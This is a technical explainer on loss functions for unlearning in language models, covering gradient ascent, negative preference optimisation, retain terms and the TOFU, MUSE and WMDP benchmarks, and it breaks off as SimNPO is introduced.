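# Negative preference optimisation, representation misdirection and other loss functions for unlearning in language models

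## What is a forget loss, and how are its effects measured?

Unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that some chosen part of what it learned no longer shows in its behaviour. For a language model, this usually means a short round of further training (fine-tuning), after which the model can no longer recall the unwanted material but keeps its other abilities. Privacy law, such as the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, prompted most of the early work. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits the term "unlearning" to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems that could forget particular data and everything derived from it. Researchers have since extended the term to the removal of copyrighted novels, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

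The clean way to remove unwanted material from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that material. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper approximations and compare the results with a retrained model where they can. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual vocabulary. The forget set is the collection of texts or question-answer pairs whose content the model should no longer recall. The retain set is the text used during unlearning to preserve the model's other behaviour. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. The retrained model is one that never saw the forget set, which makes it the ideal result.

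In principle, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set. Researchers who work on a large model that someone else trained rarely have that data, so they use ordinary text instead, often from Wikipedia. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, researchers cannot always be sure the forget set was in the training data.

### From tokens to a loss

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, any probability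 that unlearning takes from an answer must go to other tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the text before it.

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the most likely token came next and 2.41 if the least likely one did. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

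Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions over the same tokens. For distributions P and Q it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

and it is zero only when the two agree. The order matters. With P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence from P to Q is 0.37 and the divergence from Q to P is 0.51.

### The two-term objective

Nearly all the methods share one form of objective, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

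$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. The forget loss, ℓ_f, removes recall of the forget set, and the retain loss, ℓ_r, protects everything else. The weight λ (zero or more) sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Suppose an update lowers the forget loss by 2 and raises the retain loss by 0.5. At λ = 1 the total falls by 1.5, so training favours the update, but at λ = 5 the total rises by 0.5, so training avoids it. Forget losses come on very different scales, so the right λ for one method is a poor guide to the right λ for another.

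The simplest retain loss is cross-entropy on the retain text, which continues ordinary training on material the model should keep. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, pair it with a forget loss that is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. They draw one retain example for each forget example, so the amount of computation grows only with the size of the forget set. Cross-entropy on the retain text rewards the model for predicting each token that occurs, but doesn't constrain how the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens.

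A KL retain term fills that gap by running the current model and the reference model over the same retain text and penalising any difference between their full next-token distributions. Papers differ in the order of the two arguments. Zhang and colleagues put the current model first, which weights the comparison by the current model's probabilities and so penalises it most for giving high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the reference model. Maini and colleagues put the reference model first, which penalises the current model most for giving low probability to tokens that were likely under the reference model. Two papers that both report "a KL retain term" may therefore have trained with somewhat different losses.

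The remaining common choice ignores the output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, compare activations, the internal numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and penalise the squared distance between the current model's activations and the frozen model's:

$$\ell_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\,\|M_{\text{updated}}(x)-M_{\text{frozen}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here M(x) is the vector of activations at one chosen layer for the text x.

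All these terms directly protect only the knowledge and skills that the retain text exercises, and researchers disagree about which text to use. Maini and colleagues expect text close in meaning to the forget set to make a good retain set, because unlearning damages related knowledge first. Li and colleagues collected such text on biology and computing, but found that an early version of their method worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because retain text from the same field risked reteaching the unwanted knowledge. Their different goals help explain the disagreement. Maini and colleagues want a model to forget a few individuals and remember others like them, whereas Li and colleagues want it to lose much of its knowledge of a specialist field.

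### Removing examples and removing knowledge

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that removing the effect of specific training examples and removing knowledge or a capability are separate problems, which researchers have been treating as one. A patient who withdraws her medical records wants the model to behave as if those records had never been in the training data. A developer worried about biological weapons wants the model to lose a body of knowledge, and can supply only samples of it. They propose calling the first problem "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the second, though most papers still use "unlearning" for both.

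Untraining and unlearning differ formally in their ideal model. Untraining aims for a model trained on the training data D without the forget set S. Unlearning, in the narrower sense, aims for a model trained on D without S_full, the set of all training examples that carry the knowledge in question. If the training data holds a thousand articles about one virus and the forget set holds ten of them, a model retrained without the ten will still learn about the virus from the other 990, so perfect untraining would change almost nothing. Perfect unlearning would change a good deal more, because its ideal model is trained without any of the thousand articles.

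How much the two differ depends on memorisation. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with Feldman's score, which is the probability that a model predicts an example's given label when trained on that example, minus the probability when trained without it. A mislabelled picture scores high because a model is unlikely to guess the wrong label without having seen it. A typical example scores near zero because other examples teach the same thing. There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues in which some algorithms coped with corrupted training data when the forget set contained every corrupted example, but failed badly when it contained only some of them.

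Removing examples and removing knowledge need different tests. When the aim is to remove examples, the model should score the same as a retrained model, which can still answer some questions correctly by generalising from other data, so pushing accuracy below that score is a failure. A common test is the membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs (often its loss on a text) to infer whether the text was in the training data. Running this attack on the forget set is of little use for testing the removal of knowledge, because a model can pass and still know the subject from other data. The tester has to question the model about the subject using material outside the forget set. A retrained model is seldom available for comparison in this case, because in practice nobody can list everything in S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues call their own definition a sketch for that reason,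 and they exclude broad capabilities that no clear subset of the data produces. The distinction is still useful because it determines whether a lower score on the forget set is always better.

### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks, WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, dominate the literature. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) classes WMDP as a test of removing knowledge, and TOFU and the news portion of MUSE as closer to tests of removing examples. The books portion of MUSE falls between the two because its memorised passages all belong to a single fictional world.

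For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on the full set and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent). Because the authors are invented, no model can have learned about them in its earlier training. Making a retrained model takes little compute, because the experimenter just fine-tunes the same starting model on the remaining authors only.

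The measure of forgetting rests on a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question the model assigns a probability to a paraphrase of the correct answer and to five false answers of the same shape. One question concerns the genre in which an author named Carmen Montenegro mostly writes; the truth is historical fiction, and a false version has romance. The ratio is

$$R=\frac{\text{average over false answers of }P(\text{false}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{paraphrase}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

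where the exponent stops long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. If the false answers average 0.1 and the true one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2 and the model plainly still favours the truth. If both sit near 0.1, the ratio is about 1.

Maini and colleagues compute the ratio on every forget question for both the unlearned model and the retrained model. They compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves, and use its p-value as the "forget quality". The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value is better, because it means the test found no significant difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the forget-set authors. A value under the customary 0.05 indicates a significant difference. For a model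 fine-tuned on all 200 authors, before any unlearning, the p-value on the 10 per cent forget set is around 10⁻¹⁹.

TOFU's companion score, model utility, combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. It is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so one low score can reduce it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

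*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, namely BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels, with articles from a fan encyclopaedia as the retain set for the novels. It tests whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content, and scores both by overlap with the true text. It also compares the success of a membership inference attack on the unlearned model with its success on the retrained one. If the attack scores 0.5 on the retrained model, no better than chance, and 0.8 on the unlearned model, the leakage is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The ideal leakage is zero. An attacker can infer that the model was trained on the forget set if the loss on that set is still too low or is abnormally high. The other three criteria are performance on the retain set, behaviour as the forget set grows, and behaviour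 under successive removal requests.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-choice questions written by specialists. *TULIP* (2026) lists 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues chose questions on precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics so that they could publish the test without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. The forget set consists of biology papers and passages from software repositories and contains none of the questions, so the forgetting has to carry over from those texts to the test. Scores are compared with chance, 25 per cent, instead of with a retrained model's scores. Zephyr-7B, an open model used in many of these experiments, starts at roughly two thirds on biosecurity but only a little over 40 per cent on cybersecurity, so its cybersecurity score has much less room to fall.

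WMDP also differs from TOFU and MUSE, which require the experimenter to fine-tune the model on the forget set before unlearning. Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning alone substantially lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions. They conclude that general ability is hard to study on those two benchmarks.

For general ability, papers on WMDP mostly report two further tests, MMLU and MT-Bench. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 57 multiple-choice tasks from elementary to professional level, and chance is again 25 per cent. Its subjects include virology and computer security, so the scores on those subjects also help measure harmless knowledge close to the forget set. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, which tests conversation. According to *GATEAU* (2024), it has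 80 questions with follow-ups, on subjects from role-play to mathematics. GPT-4 marks each reply from 1 to 10, and the result is the average mark. Results on the two tests can differ sharply. One older method that Li and colleagues tried left Zephyr-7B with about 45 per cent on MMLU, well above chance, but an MT-Bench score of 1.00, the lowest possible.

### What the losses act on

Forget losses can be grouped by the part of the model's computation they change, much as Fan and colleagues group them. Some lower the probability of the answer. Gradient ascent does this by raising the prediction loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also raises that loss, but does so more weakly as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Answer-token suppression lowers the probability of the specific answer tokens and sets a target for the rest of the distribution.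 Other losses train the model to give a replacement answer, such as "I don't know". Representation misdirection (RMU) moves the activations that forget texts produce towards a chosen vector, usually a random one.

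## Why does gradient ascent wreck a model, and how does negative preference optimisation slow the damage?

Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest forget loss, raises the cross-entropy on the forget set. Training software works by lowering a loss, so in practice the experimenter reverses the sign and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

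Here x is a question or the opening of a text, y is its answer or continuation, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to y. The loss is −0.69 for an answer with probability 0.5, −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and it keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The usual argument for GA, as Zhang and colleagues set it out, is that training lowered the loss on the forget set, so raising it again should roughly undo that training and leave something close to the retrained model. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), disputes this. The parameters of a large network depend on the whole path that training took, and a local step that raises the loss on the forget set does not retrace that path. Another weakness is that the retrained model's loss on the forget set is finite, but nothing in the GA loss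 stops the ascent at that value, so even if the parameters pass close to the retrained model, they keep going.

### Why the push never fades

In the earlier three-token example, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Let the first token be the answer to forget, with probability p. A GA step of size 1 lowers the answer's logit by 1 − p and raises every other logit by that token's own probability. The first step lowers the answer's logit by 0.33. As the answer becomes less likely, 1 − p grows, so each step lowers the logit by more. Over six steps, the answer's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.54, 0.35, 0.15, 0.04, 0.007 and 0.001. The next step lowers the logit by 0.999, and the decrease per step stays near 1 for as long as training continues.

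Ordinary training has the same factor, 1 − p, but it raises p towards 1, so the steps shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes p towards 0, where the factor is largest.

GA raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the second most likely token gains most. In the example, it holds 98 per cent of the probability after six steps. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that a model can raise its loss on an answer either by lowering the answer's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. GA does not distinguish between the two, and it can leave a model giving a wrong token very high probability when the aim was only to make the right one less likely.

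Zhang and colleagues use a slightly larger toy to show what happens to the weights. Their softmax classifier computes the logit of each class l as the product of a weight vector θ_l and an input vector x. For an example whose true class is l, the gradient of the GA loss with respect to θ_l is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=(1-p_l)\,x\;\approx\; x\quad\text{when } p_l\approx 0$$

Once the classifier has forgotten the example, each further step subtracts the same multiple of x from the weights, so the distance they move grows in proportion to the number of steps.

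This harms the model's other predictions because the same weights process every input. Each step changes the logit of class l on any other input x′ in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs, x·x′. Suppose the inputs have length 1, the step size is 0.01 and the overlap is 0.3. A thousand steps then lower that logit on x′ by 3, which by itself divides the odds of class l by about 20, even if l is the right answer for x′.

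A language model ends in a layer of this kind, although the layer's inputs also change during unlearning. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to multilayer perceptrons, the feedforward networks that make up part of every block of a language model. It shows that as the GA loss goes to infinity, so do the logits. If the inputs to the final layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without limit; otherwise, the gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. Growth in the last layer can then spread backwards to earlier ones. The proof doesn't cover attention layers, though in the paper's experiments the feedforward weights grew far more than the attention weights.

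*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains the same problem differently. It writes the GA gradient for each token as 1/p times the gradient of p, and attributes the damage to the factor 1/p, which grows as the token becomes less likely. This growing factor is consistent with the constant push that Zhang and colleagues describe, because the gradient of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), so the product is again 1 − p. The factor 1/p cancels the factor p, which would otherwise have shrunk the gradient and brought the process to rest.

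Wang and colleagues also measured the damage in Llama-2-7B as it forgot 5 per cent of TOFU. At each step they took the dot product of the gradient of the forget loss and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on a given set of text. This estimates how a step of unlearning changes the loss on that text, and a negative value means that the loss rises. For GA the values on the text to be kept were strongly negative and closely matched those on the forget set in both size and timing. The damage was greatest between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, and in layers near the input. Later the values returned towards zero in most of the network, but this does not mean that the model recovered, because the effects accumulate. In the output layer the values stayed large to the end, as one would expect from the softmax example.

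### Catastrophic collapse

Zhang and colleagues named the result "catastrophic collapse". When they ran GA alone on TOFU, model utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, although the model was not regaining the answers. This happened because forget quality measures resemblance to the retrained model, and a model that gives the true answer a probability near zero resembles the retrained model no more closely than one that still has the answer memorised. The collapsed models produced gibberish or repeated the same few words.

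GA could be stopped before it does too much damage, but the right stopping point is hard to identify. With 1 per cent of the authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in the best stopping point across tasks. The experimenter can recognise the peak only by comparing against a retrained model, and unlearning was supposed to make retraining unnecessary.

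### What a retain term can and cannot do

The more common remedy is to add a retain loss. Gradient difference, also written GradDiff or GA+RT, goes uphill on the forget set and downhill on the retain set in the same step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha_f\nabla\ell(\theta_t;D_f)-\alpha_r\nabla\ell(\theta_t;D_r)$$

where ℓ is ordinary cross-entropy and α_f and α_r are the two step sizes. The retain gradient is small at first, because the model already predicts the retain text well. As the ascent begins to spoil those predictions the retain gradient grows and pulls the parameters back, so the collapse comes later.

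The retain term leaves the ascent term unchanged, and the ascent term still pushes on a forgotten example at close to full strength. The retain term opposes that push only where a change in the parameters alters the predictions on the retain text. In the linear classifier, the forgotten input x has a part that lies in the span of the retain inputs and a part at right angles to them. Drift along the first part raises the retain loss, so the retain term resists it, but drift along the second leaves the retain loss unchanged and continues without limit. A language model has billions of parameters and the retain set holds perhaps a few thousand passages, so the parameters can drift in many ways that affect other text without changing the retain loss.

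The evidence mostly supports this. Garg and colleagues found that weights still grew excessively under gradient difference, and concluded that the ascent term was the main cause. Their remedy keeps the cross-entropy loss but passes the trainable weights through a bounded function, such as a sine, to limit how large they can get. Wang and colleagues paired gradient ascent with a KL retain term and capped the size of each gradient. Utility was still zero on both Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 after forgetting 5 or 10 per cent of TOFU. The cap limits the size of each step, but the steps still add up because they all go in the same direction.

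Gradient difference does not always make a model collapse. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen unlearning methods on Llama 3 models of three sizes. With 10 per cent of TOFU to forget, gradient difference left the 1-billion-parameter model with a utility of 0.47, higher than NPO's 0.30, but the 8-billion-parameter model's general utility collapsed. The forget and retain questions in TOFU share much of their wording (by the paper's count, 44 per cent of the word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set), so the retain term can counteract more of the damage than it could if the texts were unrelated. The forget and retain terms can therefore balance, but the loss does not guarantee it, and a setting that works for one model may fail on another.

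### From preference optimisation to NPO

Zhang and colleagues wanted a forget loss whose push fades by itself once an example is forgotten. They found one in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training a model on people's choices between answers. Each training example has a prompt x, an answer y_w that people preferred and an answer y_l that they rejected (w for "win", l for "lose"). The DPO loss is

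$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

π_ref is the frozen reference model. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the positive constant β, the "inverse temperature", sets how sharply the loss responds to a change in the probabilities.

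With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69, because the current model and the reference model agree before training, so both logarithms are zero and σ(0) is 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the logarithms become 0.69 and −0.69. Their difference is 1.39, the sigmoid of that is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on probabilities relative to the reference model, so a low initial probability for the rejected answer does not reduce it.

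A forget set contains answers to reject and, in most cases, nothing to prefer in their place. (One can supply "I don't know" as the preferred answer, which gives a different method.) Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each forget example as a rejected answer and delete the term for the preferred one. Write r for the ratio that remains:

$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The sigmoid now has −β log r inside it. Because e^(β log r) is r^β, the sigmoid equals 1/(1 + r^β), and the negative logarithm of that is log(1 + r^β). With a factor of 2/β in front in place of 1/β, this gives the negative preference optimisation loss:

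$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO removes the preferred answer from DPO's loss, which Wang and colleagues note is a heuristic. DPO compares two answers, but NPO has only one, so it can only compare the current model with the model before unlearning. The case for NPO therefore has to rest on how the resulting loss behaves.

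This loss cannot fall below zero, because r^β is positive and so log(1 + r^β) is too. It approaches zero as the answer's probability vanishes. Unlearning starts at r = 1, where the loss per example is (2/β) log 2, or about 1.39 for β = 1 and 13.9 for β = 0.1. Training can therefore lower the loss on one example by at most that amount, whereas GA can lower its loss without limit.

As β goes to zero, the floor drops away and NPO turns into GA. For small β, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, so log(1 + r^β) is approximately log 2 + (β/2) log r, and multiplying by 2/β leaves

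$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log r]$$

The first term is a constant. The second is the GA loss minus another constant, the average log-probability under the reference model. Neither constant affects the gradient, so the two methods train identically as β approaches 0. A larger β makes NPO differ more from GA.

### How the push fades

A floor under the loss would not by itself make for gentle training, since the parameters might still rush towards it. What matters is the gradient. Differentiating the NPO loss gives

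$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[W\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right],\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

This is the GA gradient with each example's contribution multiplied by a weight W. At the start r is 1, so W is 1 for any β. Without the factor of 2 in the loss, NPO would start at half the strength of GA. As the answer becomes less likely, W falls towards zero at a speed that depends on β.

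| r: current probability ÷ reference probability | GA | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.5 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At β = 1, the weight on an answer that has become a hundred times less likely falls to 2 per cent of its original value. At β = 0.1 it is still 77 per cent, and it does not reach 2 per cent until r is down to 10⁻²⁰. Because r compares probabilities for the whole answer, which are products over tokens, a 50-token answer reaches 10⁻²⁰ when each token has fallen to about 40 per cent of its earlier probability. For the same fall in per-token probability, a given β therefore reduces the weight much more on long answers than on short ones.

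The three-token example compares the two losses. The push is how much the next step will lower the answer's logit. For NPO, the push is W(1 − p).

| Steps taken | GA: probability of the answer | GA: next push | NPO, β = 1: probability of the answer | NPO: next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

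Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) update the model in about the same way at first. They diverge once the answer is no longer the model's most likely output, which is roughly when lowering its probability further stops being useful. In Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues saw the average weight NPO gives to examples fall quickly from 1 to 0 during training. The examples that kept a high weight tended to be those whose removal did little harm to other text. The weighting therefore has a benefit beyond that of stopping early, but an imperfect one. The same examples often contributed little to the forgetting, and some with a middling weight did considerable damage.

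### Linear against logarithmic drift

Zhang and colleagues back the intuition with a theorem about a much simpler model, logistic regression with two classes. Let n be the number of forget examples, η the step size and t the number of steps. Up to constant factors, the distance the model moves from its starting point is

$$\text{GA: }\;\frac{\eta\,t}{\sqrt{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{NPO: }\;\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(1+C\,\frac{\eta\,t}{n}\right)$$

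where C is a constant. GA moves in proportion to the number of steps, NPO in proportion to its logarithm.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Let b be the amount by which unlearning has lowered the log-odds of an answer. Under GA, b grows at a roughly constant speed c. Under NPO, that speed is multiplied by W, which shrinks roughly like e^(−βb), so b grows ever more slowly and follows (1/β) log(1 + βct). With c = 1 and β = 1, b reaches 100 under GA and 4.6 under NPO after 100 units of time. After 10,000 units, it reaches 10,000 under GA and 9.2 under NPO. With β = 0.1, the NPO figures are 24 and 69. NPO slows the divergence but never stops it completely, and Zhang and colleagues think that some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning.

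The theorem needs strong assumptions. There must be no more forget examples than input dimensions, and the inputs must be linearly independent, bounded in length and nearly orthogonal, meaning that the overlap between any two is at most a small constant divided by n. Near-orthogonality ensures that a step on one example barely affects the others. This condition can hardly hold for twenty questions about one invented author, because they share a name and a lot of phrasing.

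There are further gaps between the theorem and a language model. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the features that feed the prediction stay fixed, while in a language model they change during training. The distance in the theorem measures how far the predictions on the forget examples have shifted. The theorem includes no retain set, so it doesn't directly measure the harm to other knowledge. It also assumes plain gradient descent. The experiments on language models used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so halving the gradient need not halve the step. The theorem gives a good reason to expect slower damage from NPO, but experiments are needed to test whether this happens in a language model.

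A synthetic experiment in the same paper suggests that NPO differs from GA by more than a smaller step size. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples, drawn from distributions with opposite tendencies, and then unlearned for 2,000 steps with a step size tuned separately for each method. They measured the KL divergence from a retrained model on both sets. NPO's best step size was ten times GA's in one version of the task and five hundred times GA's in the other. In the version where the two sets came from different regions, both methods got very close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. On the retain set, GA then moved steadily away from the retrained model, with or without a retain term, while NPO with a retain term moved away slowly and levelled off.

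### The TOFU experiments of 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had released the year before. They compared GA and NPO, each alone and with either a cross-entropy or a KL retain term, along with several methods that train the model to answer "I don't know". Each method ran for 10 epochs (passes over the forget set) with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32 examples, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. They counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

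When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the authors, some older methods also passed that mark, and the NPO variants came close to perfect forget quality with competitive utility. At 5 per cent, only NPO variants passed. At 10 per cent, every older method failed, and only NPO with a cross-entropy retain term forgot meaningfully while preserving utility well. These comparisons use the epoch where each method's forget quality was highest, which favours methods that collapse afterwards. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau within several epochs, so the stopping point mattered much less. When asked about a forgotten author, the NPO model with a retain term gave a fluent but wrong answer in the usual form, and it still answered other questions correctly.

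Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10 per cent task, expecting it to protect utility. Utility rose throughout, but to their surprise forget quality also improved as the weight went from 0 to about 2, and only then declined. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. This is plausible because forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one. The retrained model has seen thousands of question-answer pairs about other invented authors and can still produce answers in that form, so an unlearned model that has lost the form matches it poorly. At higher weights the retain term presumably starts to outweigh the forget term.

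Zhang and colleagues found that the models that forgot well had a moderate KL divergence from the reference model on the forget set, although Chen and Yang had included a term in 2023 that rewarded greater divergence. Under GA the divergence exploded, with or without a retain term, while under NPO, which forgot well, it rose slowly and levelled off. In the synthetic task, training towards uninformative labels gave too little divergence and also did badly. A model that has lost a few facts should still write ordinary English about the subject, so its predictions should differ from the old ones mainly at the words that carry those facts.

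NPO with a retain term was the only method with meaningful forget quality when the forget set was 20 or 30 per cent of the authors. At 50 per cent, the standard version reached only about 0.001, though this was still well above the other methods. Raising the retain weight to 5 for the 50 per cent task, and to 12 for a 90 per cent task, brought forget quality above 0.05 with utility above 0.55. However, for all these larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality on the standard 10 per cent subset, because TOFU supplied the paraphrased and false answers only for that part. The scores are therefore evidence of forgetting only for those 20 authors, and readers have to assume that the model also forgot the other 80 in the 50 per cent task and the other 160 in the 90 per cent task. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the retain weights on the same benchmark.

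All of this evidence comes from one model and one set of invented biographies. Later work has confirmed the finding about collapse better than the finding about forget quality. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a KL retain term, GA's utility fell to zero, while NPO's fell from 0.63 to 0.53 after forgetting 5 per cent and to 0.51 after forgetting 10 per cent. Yet NPO's forget quality was far below 0.05 at both sizes. NPO also missed the 0.05 mark in the 2026 comparison by Yin and colleagues, as did the other thirteen methods. Different settings may explain the gap with the earlier results, as Wang and colleagues trained for half as many epochs, but NPO's success on that measure is still fragile.

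### What a fading push gives up

NPO's weakening push also limits how much a model can forget. Yin and colleagues analyse training with a retain term, which is nearly always present, and show that NPO's push on a token shrinks roughly in proportion to p^β. Because the forget and retain sets share words and phrasing, the retain term tends to keep the probability of forgotten tokens up as the forget term weakens, and training settles where the two balance. The researchers located this point by measuring the margin between the log-probabilities of the correct token and its strongest rival at the most uncertain position in each answer. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, including NPO's, the margin stayed higher than in a retrained model. By their analysis, further epochs of the same loss would not move the balance point. Methods that left a higher margin also tended to recover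 more of the forgotten answers after a little retraining. GA's push does not fade in this way and can go past the balance point, but in their tests it destroyed the model's utility within tens of steps.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, also criticise the frozen reference model, because it requires keeping a second copy of the model and because the comparison becomes less informative as the current model moves away from its starting point. They add that although NPO's formula needs no retain data, in practice it usually needs a retain term to protect general knowledge. The formula for W also gives every forget example the same initial weight, because r starts at 1 regardless of how well the model knew the answer. It then applies one weight to all the tokens in an answer, including words such as "the" and "of" that don't need to be forgotten. To address these flaws, SimNPO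 removes the reference model, and some versions of NPO weight each token separately.

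## What do the later versions of negative preference optimisation change?

At the first step, NPO gives every forget example a weight of 1, however well the model knew the answer. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call the resulting problem "reference model bias". Three of NPO's four designers co-wrote the paper.

The bias continues after the first step. For example, if β = 0.1, the reference model might give two 10-token answers log-probabilities of −1 and −40. By the time training has lowered the first answer's log-probability to −40, its weight has fallen to 0.04. The second answer started at −40 with a weight of 1, so NPO gives it about 25 times as much weight as the first at the same probability.

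Fan and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by splitting TOFU's 5 per cent forget set in half and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on one half plus the retain set. They then used NPO to unlearn both halves. Forget quality was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the unseen half. This is fairly strong evidence that NPO under-forgets what a model knows best, although the measure is a little odd here because the model scored only 0.01 on the unseen half even before unlearning.

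Their evidence on answer length is weaker. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. They explain the gap with a rough calculation in which NPO forgets long answers faster because more tokens contribute to the gradient. That calculation holds only when β times the answer length is small. With their formula and β = 0.1, a 20-token answer takes 0.75 times as long as a 10-token answer to halve its probability per token, but a 50-token answer takes 1.24 times as long as the 10-token one because its weight falls so quickly.

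### SimNPO

Deleting the reference probability from NPO's weight would leave a constant, and the method would be gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO by Meng and colleagues that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The SimNPO loss is

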